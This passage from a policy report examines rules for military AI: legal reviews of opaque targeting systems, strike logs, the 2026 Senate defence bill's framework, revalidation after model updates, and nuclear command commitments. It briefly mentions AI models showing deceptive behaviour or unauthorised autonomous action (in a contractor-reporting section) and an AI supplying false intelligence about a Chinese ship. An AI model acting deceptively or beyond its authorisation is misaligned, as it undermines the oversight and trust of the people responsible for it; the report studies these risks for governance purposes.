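These reports contain little evidence about drift, and none identifies a strike that went wrong because a model's performance had declined. The Minab label was apparently correct until the site changed, which fits the broad definition of drift, but the error was in a record that anyone with access could read rather than in a model's learned behaviour. Lavender's changing cut-off and Delta's frequent updates show how a system can come to differ from the version that an army tested.

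The clearest public case of possible escalation occurred in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Walker (2026) writes in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China* that an analyst at a special operations command had used AI to identify the ship's cargo, and that the AI supplied the false information. The military sent aircraft and prepared to board the ship before it realised the mistake.

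One source judged that the incident "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. False intelligence about Chinese ships predates AI. In 1993 the United States accused the freighter Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors found none on board.

The 2026 incident still matches the danger described in the definition of escalatory misuse more closely than anything reported from Gaza or Ukraine. The United States was fighting Iran when an analyst accepted a false AI output that nearly led US forces into a confrontation with a third country that had nuclear weapons. The incident also resembles the failure that the crisis simulations did not test, because the AI supplied a false fact rather than recommending force, and people decided how to respond.

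## Rules against opacity

Opacity in a military AI system causes different problems for different people. An officer needs to know whether to trust the label on the screen, a lawyer needs to know whether the army may use the system, and an investigator needs to know why the system picked the wrong vehicle. A rule that helps one of them may not help the others.

### Legal review of a system nobody can read

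Article 36 requires a legal review of any new weapon, "means or method of warfare". The review can conclude that use would be lawful in some circumstances and unlawful in others. The state's own lawyers conduct it, usually in secret, and no outside body checks their work. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

A legal reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can direct it at a specific military target. The last question is usually the hardest to answer for AI, but a lawyer can answer it without knowing why the system produced each output. Lawyers who review a guided bomb rely on trials that measure where it lands and don't read its software. For a model that labels vehicles, the equivalent evidence is how often it labels civilian vehicles as military in each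 setting where the army plans to use it.

By Ladkin's calculation, about 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that a model's error rate is at most one in 1,000. An army that wanted to use the model in forests, deserts, snow, farmland and towns would have to test it on 3,000 civilian vehicles in each setting, or 15,000 in all, without an error. The lawyer could then approve the model for those settings and forbid its use elsewhere. But if nobody knows which cues the model relies on, the lawyer can't tell whether a new camera or a dusty road takes it outside the approved conditions.

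In the part of her book published by the Miller Center, Deeks writes that government lawyers may be unable to trace the training data a contractor used, and so can't tell whether it was collected unlawfully. A treaty or statute may also assume that a person will make a particular judgement, so it is unclear whether software may make it instead. She recommends that lawyers, ethicists and military operators insist on working closely with the engineers who build and test these systems. Otherwise engineers may settle legal questions without noticing. For example, an engineer who sets the score at which a vehicle counts as hostile also decides how many civilian vehicles the army will flag.

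A weapons review takes place before use and does not determine whether a particular strike is lawful. It may also not cover decision-support systems, because a government can argue that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

### Records for reconstructing a strike

Good records help investigators most. Suppose a missile destroys a civilian bus that a model had labelled a military truck, and the army kept a full log:

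| Record | Entry | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Drone image taken at 10:02 | The bus had luggage on its roof, and dust hid its windows |
| Model | Version 7.3 and its settings | Which model to run again |
| Recommendation | "Military truck", score 0.92, shown at 10:04:00 | What the officer saw |
| Human decision | Approved at 10:04:20, with an earlier image left unopened | The officer took 20 seconds and missed available evidence |
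| Outcome | Photographs from the ground the next day | The vehicle was a bus |

Investigators would first run the stored image through the stored model. A different label would suggest that the log was wrong or that the officer had been using another version. If the label was the same, they could edit out the luggage and run the model again. A much lower score would show that the luggage was part of the cause. They could then search the army's stored images for other vehicles with luggage on the roof, to find mistaken strikes nobody had reported.

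Investigators can learn little about an officer from the log of a single decision, but they can use months of logs to check whether human review works. Suppose the officer approved 198 of 200 recommendations, and later checks found that 20 of the 200 were wrong. Even if both rejections were correct, the officer approved 18 of the 20 mistakes. Investigators would know that human review was failing without having to explain how the system produced any of its recommendations.

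An army could easily store every version of a model it used, since a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Access is harder if the model runs on a supplier's servers, and the contract would then have to require the supplier to keep each version and let investigators run it. For a language-model agent, investigators would also need the full context, including any summaries that replaced earlier instructions.

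The accident record strongly supports this tool. The Vincennes recordings let Fogarty correct the crew's memories. American commanders left recorders unused before Dhahran, which shows that a rule must require armed forces to switch recorders on as well as buy them.

### The Senate committee's framework

The annual defence authorization bill sets much of American military policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for fiscal 2027 with detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted them. They also include much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly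 amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that Kelly wanted to keep people in authority over lethal force.

The June rules are not law. A Senate vote to take up the bill failed by 50 to 46 in July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text that draws on its own version and the one the House passed in July. Its announcement does not list which provisions survived. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), keeps at least the title of a Senate section on an alternative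 way of testing some weapons programmes. That section is separate from the AI framework, so its inclusion does not show whether the framework survived.

The framework is section 1647 of the June draft, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026):

| Subject | What the June draft would require |
|---|---|
| Human judgment | Commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force; they can supervise and stop a system when its design makes this appropriate; they practise identifying targets by hand |
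| Data for operators | Enough information about a system's status and "decision logic" to understand and control it |
| Records | Target-selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, kept for review after an attack |
| Approval | Reviews before development and before fielding, each with a legal review; approval lasts three years and extends to substantially similar variants |
| Testing | Realistic trials that include enemy action and unexpected behaviour, with further tests after changes |
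| Incidents | A central repository of failures and near misses |
| Prohibitions | No AI decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon; no lethal force by an autonomous weapon without appropriate human judgment; limits on monitoring people in the United States |

The draft also makes it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the defence secretary chooses, would approve systems after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Directive 3000.09 currently requires three senior officials to approve a system at each stage (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The draft would therefore make the list of checks stricter but require fewer people to approve a system.

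### Gaps in the draft

The draft doesn't define "decision logic", so a supplier might offer a heat map or a language model's account of its own reasoning, and experiments have found weaknesses in both. The list of required records also omits the model's version, which investigators need to repeat the calculation reliably. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

Better evidence supports the requirement to practise identifying targets by hand. Patriot officers had lost some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic, and people in the aircraft experiments resisted wrong advice more often when they could check it. Showing officers the decision logic might also help them, but it might make them approve more recommendations, right or wrong.

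The framework covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports validating a target, deciding to attack it, acquiring it or planning the engagement. It would therefore require legal reviews of some software that never fires a weapon, which Article 36 may not require. But the list does not mention finding and ranking possible targets, which Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike. Pentagon lawyers could argue that such a tool falls outside the rules, while critics could reply that recommending a target supports validating it. The rules probably would not cover the false report about the Chinese ship, because the analyst was identifying cargo, not choosing a target for a lethal attack.

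The draft exempts operator-supervised systems that intercept urgent or massed attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. This would probably exclude Patriot and Aegis, the weapons with the best-documented accidents, from the duties on records and approval when they are used for air defence, though not from incident reporting.

The draft divides AI tools into two levels and applies the testing rules in full only to the higher one. A tool reaches that level if it uses certain protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. The definition does not include danger to civilians, so reviewers could classify a targeting tool without considering that danger, although the tool would probably qualify because of its importance to the mission.

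Under a final clause, the section does not prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis, conflict or war. Commanders would probably rely on this clause when they were using AI most.

The ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons addresses only a small part of the opacity problem, because an opaque system can still supply the evidence behind a launch decision. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

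The House committee's version was less detailed but addressed responsibility more directly. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would have required procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. If the bus strike happened under such a rule, investigators would know whose decision to examine even if nobody could explain the label.

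### Reporting incidents and near misses

The Senate draft's repository would collect the near misses that accident inquiries rarely cover, including cases where a system selected the wrong target and a person stopped the attack. The defence secretary would have to model the repository, as far as practicable, on aviation safety reporting, and operators could raise concerns about a weapon's reliability without reprisal. The House Armed Services Committee also included an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" in an early text.

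A repository can contain only errors that someone notices. Suppose a model mislabels 50 vehicles every month. If units check a tenth of cases, they might report five errors. If they start to check a fifth, they might report ten, although the model is no worse. The repository would need to record how many cases each unit checked, or commanders might punish the units that checked the most.

In American civil aviation, NASA rather than the regulator collects confidential reports from pilots and others. Under the Senate draft, the Pentagon would collect the reports itself. It would share lessons internally but would not have to publish them, and the annual report to Congress would only have to cover how the department is administering the section.

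Another section of the Senate draft would require large AI contractors to report problems with their models, including deceptive behaviour and unauthorised autonomous action. It would apply to contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with leading AI companies could meet the first condition. A contractor would have 72 hours after discovering an acute national security risk to tell the Pentagon, which would then have seven days to tell Congress. A single labelling error, such as a mislabelled bus, would probably not count as an acute risk, even if the fault behind it affected thousands of other labels.

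### Oversight of classified systems

Congress has used successive defence bills to require the Pentagon to inform it about autonomous weapons in three ways, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report each year until 2029 on the weapons it approves and deploys under the directive. Since the fiscal 2026 law, it must also notify the committees within 30 days if it waives the directive's review for urgent military need. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must explain the reason, the system and the expected duration. According to an article in Lawfare, the same provision also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis.

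A waiver can last longer than expected without a new notice. Basumallik and colleagues would require an update whenever the Pentagon extends a waiver, and regular updates on waivers with no end date. They also note that the Senate draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether officials could still bypass the review.

The fiscal 2026 law also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but "major" means at least 500 users a year. A model that advises a small headquarters could fall well below that threshold and still have far greater consequences than a widely used one. Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how the Pentagon will assess such systems.

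Notification helps only if the people who receive it can understand and question it. Deeks quotes the staff of a congressionally created AI commission, who interviewed numerous officials and found that many would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". American freedom-of-information law also does not apply to contractors, which limits what outsiders can obtain by request.

Auditors with security clearances could run the model on inputs they choose, as outside researchers do with civilian chatbots, and compare the results with the supplier's claims. They would learn much less if they could see only tests chosen by the supplier. Auditors also need a way to report to Congress if the department ignores them.

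The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate classified programmes from inside the department, but the defence secretary may stop an inquiry on national security grounds. The inspector general must then inform Congress. The General Accounting Office was more independent when it investigated Dhahran for Congress, and it published its findings within a year of the attack.

The long wait for the Minab findings shows that congressional requests are weak without deadlines. The waiver notices are a better model because they have a deadline and must be unclassified. Congress could require the same of reports on inquiries into civilian deaths, with a classified annex for details that would help an enemy.

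### Explanations or proven performance

Regulators could require a system to give reasons for its outputs, or require proof that its error rate is low enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer the second approach, which fits their call for criteria based on behaviour. The Senate draft would require both.

A strict duty to explain could force an army to use a worse system. Suppose a program with readable rules wrongly flags 30 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, while an opaque model flags five. Allowing only the readable program would add 25 wrong flags for every 1,000 civilian vehicles. Officers can also misuse explanations, whereas the West Point cadets responded sensibly to the information that an adviser had passed extensive tests.

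The model's five errors still matter. If the 1,000 vehicles included five ambulances and the model flagged all of them, it would be 99.5 per cent accurate but wrong about every ambulance. Testers could discover this without an explanation by counting errors for each type of vehicle, but only if they had thought to treat ambulances as a type. An explanation could reveal a group that nobody had considered, such as vehicles with roof racks, and the testers could then collect more images of them. Explanations are therefore most useful before approval, as a source of new tests, and whether the army may use the model should depend on the test results.

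After a mistaken strike, investigators can't use an average error rate to determine why the model chose a particular vehicle. They need the records and a working copy of the model, and a law can require both now, before researchers can explain neural networks. This requirement is more practical than one for "decision logic", because an inspector can check whether a stored model runs and reproduces its recorded output.

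If the error lay in the military's own records, as the leaks suggest, neither a good test result nor a full explanation would necessarily have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. Requiring targeting software to show officers the date of each record beside the most recent image of the site would be a simpler rule, and might have helped more.

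## Rules against behavioural drift

Approval before fielding covers one version of a system, in the conditions its testers expected. The approval stays in force if snow falls, the supplier retrains the model or an agent works on one task for days, even though the evidence behind it may no longer hold. Armies could repeat the whole process after every change, but *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, points out that a system can't keep pace with weekly updates if it needs certification from scratch after each patch.

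Recent proposals therefore keep the first approval but attach conditions to it. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI, an approval has an expiry date, a list of conditions that would cancel it and a plan for detecting them. Reviewers reassess the system on a schedule and whenever one of those conditions arises, without rerunning every test. *R-BED* is still a proposal, and it describes the benefit of its method for allocating monitoring as a hypothesis.

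### Tools for a system that changes

Engineers call the conditions in which a system has performed acceptably its operational design domain. For a model that recognises vehicles, these might be daylight, bare ground, one type of camera and a distance of 500 to 1,500 metres. A unit with such a list can notice some kinds of drift, such as a change from bare ground to snow, without verifying any outcomes. The list is more useful if it includes numbers. A written limit of eight hours' running time, for example, would have given the Patriot crew at Dhahran a clear limit to follow. But the list can't include conditions nobody has thought of, such as the absence of the trees that stood beside tanks in the training images.

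Freezing a version means fixing its parameters, its confidence threshold and any standing instructions, so that the system in use is the one the testers examined. An agent's context keeps growing, so its approval would also have to fix the software that summarises that context and set a maximum task length.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, lists retraining, new sensors, network changes, new users and new tasks among the changes that should prompt a review of a system. A minor change may need only regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken. A change to core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. The paper warns against deploying an update merely because its average score has improved.

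The usefulness of each tool depends on the cause of the drift:

| Tool | The world changes | The supplier changes the model | A long task changes an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved conditions | Reveal changes that someone listed | Little help | Help if they limit task length |
| Frozen version | No help | Prevents unannounced changes | Not enough, because the context still grows |
| Repeat tests | Need data from the new conditions | Most useful here | Need trials as long as real tasks |
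| Monitoring in use | Can reveal changes nobody listed | Can catch errors the tests missed | Can reveal broken rules |
| Return to an earlier version | Little help, because the old version meets the same snow | Restores known behaviour | A restart restores the instructions but may lose work |

If the world has changed, the army may have to withdraw the system, or restrict it to the conditions it can still handle, until a new version is ready.

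### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires more than a single approval. Before certain autonomous weapons enter service, senior officials must verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in each weapon's surroundings, data and use. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Any change made after the first operational tests must pass tests showing that it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

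The directive requires a weapon that has passed senior review to go through another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the reviewers approved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the directive doesn't define a substantial update or specify how often to re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. The directive does offer a partial test, since a difference counts as substantial if it takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

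Whether a retrained weapon needs a new review can therefore depend on the wording of that approval. A version retrained for snow might need no new review if reviewers had approved the weapon for "ground vehicles in Europe", but probably would if they had approved it for "bare ground in daylight". A project office that wants to avoid repeat reviews has a reason to ask for a broad approval at the start.

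The rules on repeat tests also fit conventional software better than learned systems. They require extra tests for each new or revised "operating state", and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new trials of the whole weapon. A drone might have three states: searching, tracking and attacking. Retraining its vehicle-recognition model leaves all three in place but can change which vehicles the drone attacks. The general duty to test changes still covers such an update, but the specific rules on operating states may not.

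Much military AI never undergoes senior review. The directive covers only weapons, and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected require testing but not senior review. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. According to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement. If the agents only give advice, their revalidation probably depends on that promise and not on the directive.

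It is also unclear how often senior reviews take place. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required one for any weapon. The rule on renewed review would not have been tested in practice by then.

The directive does not appear to have changed since January 2023. The president's 90-day deadline for an update had passed by late September, but the version history on GlobalSpec, a standards library, lists no later version, though such listings can lag. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update to the definitions. A revision that only redefined autonomy would leave "substantially" as vague as it is now. The Senate's draft defence bill would leave a similar gap, because its three-year approvals would also cover "substantially similar" variants.

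Other American documents fill some of the gaps. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software. It finds that the rules cover AI testing explicitly only when combined with separate guidance from the department's chief digital and AI office. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes attaching evidence to each explicit claim about a system and keeping this record up to date while the system is in use. After an update, testers could see which claims need new evidence, such as one about accuracy in snow, and which do not, such as one about where the old training data came from.

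### Britain's 2024 rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), cover planning tools and target-recognition software as well as weapons.

| | US directive, 2023 | British directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Most AI in defence, including decision support |
| Tests after an update | Critical safety features | Existing and new behaviour |
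| Monitoring | Changes in surroundings, data and use | Surroundings and performance |
| Exceptions | Waiver of senior review for urgent military need | Teams may adapt rules they cannot meet, after a risk assessment |

The British duty to test existing behaviour is meant to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. It is broader than the American duty because it also covers abilities that nobody has classed as critical safety features, such as labelling delivery vans correctly. But the British rules are no more precise about thresholds. They require monitoring "at an appropriate rate" and leave each team to decide what that means.

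Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the British rules a stronger foundation than the American ones but note that they aren't a binding regulatory framework. The rules bind the ministry's staff wherever they use the word "must", but without the force of law. The cover note calls them an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) described the department as being at "a formative stage", with remaining gaps in skills and data management. The report was a self-assessment based on statements from the senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the department. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for people who build or supply military AI. The 2024 rules include a commitment to a review at least every two years, which made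 the first one due in November 2026.

The main weakness is now in contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) finds that the duty to monitor performance has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, but not training data or model parameters. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. The additional data makes more frequent retraining possible, and each new version needs testing.

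### One update from new data to renewed approval

Suppose an army has approved version 7.3 of a vehicle-recognition model for use in daylight on bare ground. Officers see its labels and decide what to attack. The approval requires the model to find at least 90 per cent of military vehicles. It may flag as military no more than 1 per cent of civilian vehicles overall, and no more than 2 per cent of any common civilian type.

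1. On day 1 it snows. The unit is now outside the approved conditions, so it switches off the labels and officers identify vehicles themselves. Version 7.2 would be no better, because it was trained on the same bare ground.
2. On days 2 to 5 the army photographs vehicles whose identity it already knows, including captured trucks and civilian traffic behind its own lines. It keeps some of the images for testing and sends the rest to the supplier.
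3. On day 6 the supplier trains version 7.4 and freezes it.
4. On day 7 testers run versions 7.3 and 7.4 on the new snow images and on stored images of bare ground. Version 7.4 fails one test.
5. On day 8 the supplier trains version 7.5, which passes every test on day 9.

| Test | Limit | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles found in snow, of 1,000 | At least 900 | 520 | 930 | 920 |
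| Military vehicles found on bare ground, of 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 940 | 935 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged in snow, of 3,000 | At most 30 | 90 | 18 | 15 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged on bare ground, of 6,000 | At most 60 | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| White vans among them flagged, of 600 | At most 12 | 3 | 30 | 6 |

Version 7.4 is much better in snow and meets both overall limits for bare ground, but it flags 5 per cent of white vans as military. The enemy had painted its trucks white for the winter, so the model learned to treat white vehicles as military. The supplier fixes this by adding white civilian vans to the training images. Testers use new photographs for version 7.5, in case the fix works only on the images that version 7.4 got wrong.

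Six errors among 600 vans are barely enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 2 per cent. Two errors among 200 vans would give the same measured rate, but the true rate could plausibly be about 3 per cent.

On days 10 and 11, version 7.5 runs in the background while officers identify vehicles without seeing its labels, and a second analyst examines any disagreements. On day 12, the army approves version 7.5 for bare ground and snow until 31 March. The approval lapses sooner if the camera changes or the enemy introduces a new type of vehicle. The army keeps version 7.3 to fall back on for bare ground if the new version causes trouble.

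Because officers choose the targets, Directive 3000.09 would not require a senior review of this update. The British rules would require the tests on both snow and bare ground, but the army would have to set the numerical limits itself.

### Whether armed forces can keep up

Although twelve days would be quick for a procurement office, units in Ukraine received updates to Delta within days. CSIS cites a 2025 European Defence Agency finding that military AI needs updates too often for a full qualification each time. It recommends a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same conditions. Changes in a model's architecture, conditions of use or risks would still need full qualification.

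This would save time, but an update's purpose is a poor guide to its effects. Retraining on more images of bare ground could also make a model worse at recognising white vans. It would be safer to run the old and new versions on stored images first, and to call an update routine only if few labels change and the new version is not noticeably worse at recognising any type of vehicle. Computers can do most of this testing. The white paper on software-defined defence describes the Evidential Tool Bus, which produces a timestamped record of what each patch changed and why, though its developers have validated it only in civilian settings.

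Verified outcomes are harder to collect quickly. Photographs of known vehicles are useful before approval, but they don't show how the model performs against an enemy who is trying to hide. Once the model is in use, detecting a fall in accuracy can take dozens or hundreds of verified cases. Monitoring the surroundings, which the British rules require separately, needs no verified cases, because a unit can track, for example, how many images contain snow.

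Suppliers can defeat these rules by changing a model without notice. CSIS recommends contracts that set a minimum notice period for material changes and require a neutral third party to hold copies of the model and its training data. The contracts would also state what triggers a decision on retraining, such as incident reports from operators, and name the person who makes that decision. Kreps proposes labelling every AI recommendation with the model's version, which would at least let a unit notice that the model had changed.

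The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for testing changes made after a weapon's first operational trials. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff. If 20 systems were each updated every two weeks, an office that could examine 100 updates a year in depth would cover 19 per cent of them, and with half the capacity it would cover less than 10 per cent. The army, navy and air force could test the rest, but they also want the systems in service quickly. In 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The manager might speed up decisions about updates but would not replace an independent tester.

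There is little public evidence on whether either country carries out the repeat tests that its rules require. CSIS reports that a 2025 inquiry by the British parliament's Defence Committee found that AI expertise had little influence on purchasing decisions. A department that struggles to judge a model when buying it will probably also struggle to judge the next version.

### A voluntary consortium for shared standards

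Simmons-Edler and colleagues want states to develop standards for these tests together through a voluntary consortium. The standards would cover how systems should behave, how well they must perform when conditions change and how to document failures that appear only after deployment. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. Members would keep revising the standards, much as engineers revise internet protocols.

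A treaty on military AI could require revalidation after updates and leave the test methods to an annex that is easier to amend than the treaty itself. This would help to answer the objection that the technology changes too quickly for a fixed treaty. For example, a treaty that set a minimum accuracy for image recognition would not cover an agent that loses a rule when software summarises its context, and amending it could take years. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in an annex that its parties can change through a simplified procedure, and in 2019 they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents.

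States with the weakest tests can stay out of a voluntary body. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that governments may resist rules for fear of losing a strategic advantage. Members would accept delays that their rivals avoided. But armies have their own reasons to test updates, since a model that mislabels vehicles can waste ammunition and kill friendly troops.

Verifying compliance would be harder. The proposal suggests that the consortium could do this, but if governments test their own systems and keep the details secret, other members will see little more than whether each system passed. Shared test images would make results easier to compare. But developers could tune their models to those images, and an enemy who obtained the results could learn the conditions in which a weapon fails.

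Allies could start with a smaller version of these rules among themselves. Kreps reports that NATO members already apply different confidence thresholds to their AI systems, so two units might act differently on the same data. A NATO review board is developing a certification standard for responsible AI, with British support. The standard could help an army decide whether to trust an ally's updated model, though it would not restrain Russia or China. Even if the allies never agreed on a pass mark, they could exchange a standard form listing each model's version, approved conditions and latest test results.

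## Rules against escalatory misuse

Repeat tests can keep a degraded model out of service, but they don't limit what leaders and commanders do with a model that works. Rules against escalatory misuse have to restrict how armed forces use AI, or slow a dispute before it grows. Governments have made the most progress on nuclear weapons, where most accept that people should stay in control but disagree about how much that control should cover.

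### Nuclear commitments

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France use nearly the same words about their own decisions. On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed more narrowly that people would keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

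The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as resolution 80/23, takes note of the British-French and US–China commitments and goes further than either:

| Commitment | Launch decision | AI warning and advice | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A person in the loop | Covered if "critical to informing" the president | National policy |
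| Britain and France | Human control and involvement | Covered if critical to informing the decision | National policy |
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control | Not mentioned | Political statement |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | No system may start a decision by itself | Human control and oversight of the whole command system | Not binding |

The US–China wording leaves a large gap because a person could make the decision with all their information coming from software. For example, one model could merge satellite and radar data and report that 40 missiles are on their way, and a second could draft three possible responses for the president to choose from. The American, British and French wording might rule this out, depending on what counts as involvement, since an officer who forwards the first model's report without checking it is involved in some sense.

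Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that the 2022 strategy doesn't mention AI advice. They want a formal ban on AI making launch decisions, and would either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or restrict it "with technical specificity". Writing those restrictions would be the hard part, and they don't do it.

One possible rule is that warning channels must stay independent. The United States seeks to confirm an attack using both satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missiles. Suppose each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day about once in a million days, or once in 2,700 years. But suppose the data from both pass through the same AI model, which makes both look like an attack once in 10,000 days. A confirmed false alarm would then occur about every 27 years, even though the sensors are as good as before.

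A government could therefore require that officers see each sensor's data before any shared model processes it. An inspector could check this more easily than "human control", and officers could still compare the sensors, as they did to end the 1979 alarm within minutes. The rule would still permit useful AI, such as a model trained on reflected sunlight, which might have recognised the error when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for missile launches in 1983. The Senate's draft ban on AI launch decisions would not require officers to see the data first.

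### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States) and the other three abstained (China, India and Pakistan).

These votes don't show that any government wants a machine to launch its missiles. The resolution covers whole systems for command, control and communications, which is more than most of these states have promised to keep under human control. It also urges states to publish their policies and report voluntarily to international forums on how they carry them out. Britain and France could object to those additions and still hold to their own policy. China abstained, although the text welcomed further declarations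 like the one China had made a year earlier.

American opposition extends beyond nuclear weapons. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes a committee vote the month before on a broader resolution about military AI, which passed 166 to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting no. The US delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over an important technology. The resolution only set up a three-day meeting and encouraged states to address the subject.

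At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

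### Whether automation could strengthen deterrence

Some strategists think automating nuclear retaliation could make nuclear war less likely. They argue that an enemy may be tempted to launch a surprise attack if it expects to kill a country's leaders before they can order retaliation, and that leaders who fear such an attack may launch at the first warning. If a machine would retaliate anyway, the enemy would gain nothing by killing the leaders, and the leaders would not need to launch so quickly. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an American system of this kind in 2019. The Soviet Union had built a partial version called Perimeter, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

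Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this view "extremely dangerous" because AI is fast, opaque and unpredictable and its behaviour can drift. Their objection is right for a machine that can launch by itself, but judging the deterrence argument requires a comparison of risks. Suppose a country faces a 0.2 per cent chance of a surprise attack each year, and an automatic system would halve it. If an accidental war would be as bad as a deliberate one, the system is worth having only if it would start a war by mistake less than once in 1,000 years. Its builders would need about 3,000 years of faultless operation to be 95 per cent confident of that, by the same statistics that apply to a vehicle detector. They could run simulated crises much faster, but nobody knows whether the simulations would resemble a real crisis.

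The deterrence argument is much stronger for automation that doesn't make decisions. Software that reroutes a president's orders around destroyed communication links also makes retaliation more certain, and it can't start a war by misreading radar data. A ban on all AI in nuclear systems would lose this benefit, so the rule needs to specify which functions it prohibits.

### A ban on AI commanders

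Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want to ban "AI generals", which they define as any system that issues battlefield commands to human soldiers, whether in ordinary language or through a control platform. Some military writers call this arrangement "minotaur warfare", because a machine is the head and people are the body. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that language models invent facts and can sound confident when they are wrong, and that soldiers may hesitate to challenge a fluent machine that their superiors have put in charge.

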